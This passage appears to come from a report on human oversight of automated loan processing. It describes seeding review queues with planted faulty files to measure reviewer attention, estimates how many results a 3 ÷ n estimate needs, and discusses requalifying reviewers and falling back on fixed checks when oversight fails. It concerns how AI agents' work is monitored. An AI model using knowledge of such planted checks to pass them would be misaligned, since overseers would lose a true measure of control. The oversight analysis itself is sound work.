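A lender can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by adding a few files with planted errors to the normal queue. The software blocks payouts on these files. With seven reviewers and one planted file each per day, the lender would have 300 results in about nine weeks, enough to apply the 3 ÷ n rule to the team. Getting 300 results for a single reviewer would take more than a year. The planted files also give reviewers practice on faults they would otherwise rarely see.

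de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a more formal version, in which the bank measures its reviewers' competence before it automates the work, then sets regular exercises and requires them to requalify. They have not tested whether this preserves skill. The initial measurement is still worth making, because a bank that skips it will have nothing to compare later results with.

Walter (2023) argues that if tests show human oversight failing to prevent harm, nobody should rely on it. A lender whose reviewers keep approving planted faults of one type would then need to find a fixed check that blocks those faults or keep the agents away from loans where they can occur. Adding a second reviewer would probably not help if both reviewers read the same summary.
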